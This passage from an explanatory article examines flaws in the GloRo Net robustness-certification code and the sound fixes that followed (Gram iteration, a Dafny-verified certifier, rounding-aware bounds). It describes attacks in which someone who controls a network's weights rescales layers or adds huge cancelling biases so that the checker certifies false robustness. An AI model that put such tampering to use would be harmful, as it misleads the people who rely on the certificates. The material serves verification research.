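When the code rescales the vector v, it divides by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. The added term makes no difference for ordinary layers, but it matters when the weights are very small. In one example, the first layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by W and Wᵀ shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1. The vector gets shorter with each repetition, and the code computed the layer's norm as about 0.94 × 10⁻⁵, below its true value of 10⁻⁵.

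An attacker can exploit this in any ReLU network, because halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the scores unchanged. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, with 98.45% accuracy and no robust training, and repeatedly rescaled its last two layers this way until the code computed a tiny Lipschitz bound. The code then reported a VRA of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified, so the true VRA is at most about 13%.

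The best GloRo Net of 2021 reached 62.8% at this radius, so 98.42% should make an expert suspicious. But an attacker who stopped the exchange earlier could probably produce a more believable figure. The likely victim is someone who downloads a model and uses the GloRo code to check its robustness. Robust training that starts from the attacker's weights does not necessarily remove the problem.

The code also handles ties incorrectly. The score for abstaining, ⊥, takes a maximum over all classes except the winner. To exclude the winner, the code sets the entry of every class whose score equals the top score to minus infinity, which also excludes any class tied with the winner. Consider a network with one input x and the scores 0.9x and −0.9x. At x = 0, both scores are 0. The program picks the first class by convention, but any negative input, however close to 0, gives the second. The margin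 bound is 1.8, so ⊥ should score 1.8ε and win. Instead, the code excludes both classes, gives ⊥ a score of minus infinity, and certifies the answer at every radius.

The same happens when only the leading classes tie. If the scores in the three-class example are 2.0, 2.0 and −2.0, the correct abstain score at ε = 0.25 is 2.71. The code uses only the third class and gets −1.0, so it certifies a point that lies on a decision boundary.

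Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find images that produce all-zero scores in their networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Those networks have no biases, so an image whose values are all zero would also produce all-zero scores.

The remaining error comes from rounding. The code stores numbers in float32, which has about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. In a network whose two weights are 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the true margin bound is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the code computed zero, probably because calculating a vector's length involves squaring its entries, and these squares are too small for float32. With a bound of zero, the code certified every output at every radius.

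Tobler and colleagues reported the rescaling and tie errors to the developers, but the released package does not seem to include a fix. Its latest version is still 1.1.1, and the release notes for that version in Safety CLI's *Gloro* list only a way to get the largest certified radius and better gradients for relaxed top-K training. As of mid-2026, the developers had last changed the public repository on 7 August 2025, according to OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code. That change may have fixed the errors in the repository, but no new release followed.

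In the *gloro* documentation, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson tell users to run power iteration to convergence before certifying. This makes the estimate of the norm more accurate, but the estimate still approaches the true value from below.

### Bounding the norm from above

To get sound bounds, Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced. It works on the matrix itself instead of a vector. Starting with M₀ = W, it repeats

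Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ

and after n repetitions gives the bound

‖W‖ ≤ (‖Mₙ‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ).

Here ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each repetition squares the singular values, so the largest one grows relative to the others and the Frobenius norm comes proportionally closer to it. Taking the square root n times undoes the squaring.

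For the 2 × 2 matrix above, the bound is √5 ≈ 2.24 before any repetition, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two. The certified radii are 0.253, 0.279 and 0.283, which approach the correct value from below. Stopping early therefore loses some certificates but never produces a false certificate.

After n repetitions, the bound is at most d^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) times the true norm of a d × d matrix. For d = 65,536, it is at most 0.14% too high after 12 repetitions, even for the matrices on which power iteration does badly. However, each repetition multiplies two whole matrices. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, that takes about 2 million multiplications, compared with about 33,000 for one repetition of power iteration.

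The numbers also grow quickly. A norm of 2 becomes 2²⁰⁴⁸ after 11 repetitions, a number with more than 600 digits. Tobler and colleagues divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm each time and cut its entries to 16 decimal places. They then add back an upper limit on the error from the cutting, so the result is still an upper bound. For square roots they use a method that also stays above the true value. To find √2, it starts at 2 and repeatedly averages the current guess r with 2/r, which gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.4142.

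### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote the whole certifier in Dafny, whose proof checker confirms that each routine meets its stated guarantee for every possible input. The main routine receives a list of scores, a table of margin bounds and a radius. If it returns "certified", any input for which the network produces those scores is locally robust at that radius. The proof takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms.

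The certifier computes with exact fractions, so rounding can't reduce a small bound to zero. For the network with the tiny weights, it gave a margin bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far too large but safe. It also does not certify the scores [0, 0], even at a radius of zero.

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with the GloRo method and compared their certifier's results with those of the original code. Computing the bounds on a laptop took from minutes to hours.

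| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | VRA, verified certifier | VRA, original code | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The difference is one image in 10,000 on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10. For each of these images, either power iteration gave a false certificate, or the certificate was correct but Gram iteration was slightly too loose to prove it. Either way, the original code was nearly right on networks that nobody had tampered with, which suggests that the errors barely affected the accuracies published in 2021. This evidence is indirect, though, because most of those accuracies came from convolutional networks with MinMax activations, which the verified certifier can't check.

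Tobler and colleagues' certifier handles only dense networks with ReLU activations and no biases. Biases would be easy to add, since they cancel in the Lipschitz bound, and Tobler and colleagues think the certifier may be extendable to convolutions. The restriction lowers accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of test images correctly, compared with 77.0% for the convolutional GloRo Net of 2021.

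Complete verifiers have much more code, so proving the whole program correct is impractical. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) instead had the verifier write out a proof of each answer. A small program, whose own correctness has a machine-checked proof, then checks what the verifier wrote.

### When the network itself rounds

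The Dafny proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding alone can invalidate a certificate. They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. If rounding makes the computed distance slightly too large, an input inside the computed radius may have a different class. Their attack moves towards the boundary by almost exactly the computed radius, then tries many nearby floating-point inputs.

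On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about half the time when the size of the change was computed in ordinary floating point, and about 5% of the time when a rigorous upper bound on that size had to be within the radius. The researchers also tested a verifier based on mixed-integer programming on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. They gave it 9,671 images, each with a radius at which they had already found an adversarial example, and it wrongly confirmed 1,531 of them as robust.

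Some of these violations make no practical difference, such as an MNIST example where the rounding error appeared only in the 13th decimal place of the radius. But the error depends on the model and the data, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is not a safe fix. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier on which their attack still worked after they reduced the radius by 0.1.

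They recommend interval arithmetic, in which a program replaces each number with a pair of limits and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

A GloRo Net usually underestimates its certified radius, but this slack does not always absorb the rounding. For each of the three networks from the Dafny experiments, Murray's search crossed the decision boundary and then moved back until it found a certified point with a differently classified point nearby. The radii at which it found these pairs depended on the number format.

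| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The radii for float32 are far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched for false certificates around the certified test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, using only images with whole 8-bit pixel values, and found none.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this would hardly change the scores, and the Lipschitz bounds do not depend on biases. But float32 can represent numbers near a million only in steps of 0.0625, so 1,000,000 + 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. The output layer's biases cancel the million but not the rounding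 error, and the layer adds up many such errors.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the Dafny certifier certified 9,549 of them. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the running network classified differently. The same change to the other networks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. These counts are lower limits because the search can miss counterexamples.

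Increasing the Lipschitz bound can't account for rounding errors. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so no finite Lipschitz constant describes the running network. Murray keeps the bound for real numbers and adds an allowance for rounding. The top class's score has to exceed each other class's score by more than εK_ij plus an upper bound on how far rounding could shift the scores, both at the image and everywhere within ε of it. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

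According to Murray, this is the first Lipschitz-based method that is both efficient and sound for networks running in floating point. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and took milliseconds per input, including on a tabular dataset with 500,000 test cases. It reduced verified robust accuracy (VRA) only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where running the network in float64 before deployment to measure the actual rounding error recovered most of the loss. The method runs Gram iteration in float64 and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

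Murray's proofs are machine-checked in the proof assistant Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program does the certifying. Murray had generative AI write that program and help with the proofs, and audited the definitions and theorem statements. Unlike the Dafny certifier, whose code is verified, Murray's program accounts for rounding in the network, but it could contain programming errors. Murray's theory requires activation functions that treat each number separately, which excludes MinMax.

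### Networks trained in low precision

The largest certified networks use even coarser arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. They had tried bfloat16 for LiResNet on ImageNet, but some numbers became too large for the format, so they returned to float32. LipNeXt avoids this problem because it relies on orthogonal matrices, which don't change the length of a vector, and needs no power iteration.

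Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic throughout training, not only in the final certification. Hu and colleagues correct the weight matrices after every epoch, which removes most of the drift but leaves rounding error. A LipNeXt network with 32 blocks multiplies by 96 such matrices. If each had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be 1.10, and a program that assumed a Lipschitz bound of 1 could overstate the certified radius by 10%. Computing an upper bound on each final matrix's norm, for example with Gram iteration, would show whether this happens.

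Running the network in bfloat16 would add further error, because the format rounds eight times more coarsely than float16. If the radii of false certificates grew in proportion, they would range from about 0.003 to 0.07, which is no longer negligible compared with the usual radius of 0.141. This is an extrapolation from Murray's three small dense networks, and rounding may behave differently in a network with a billion parameters.
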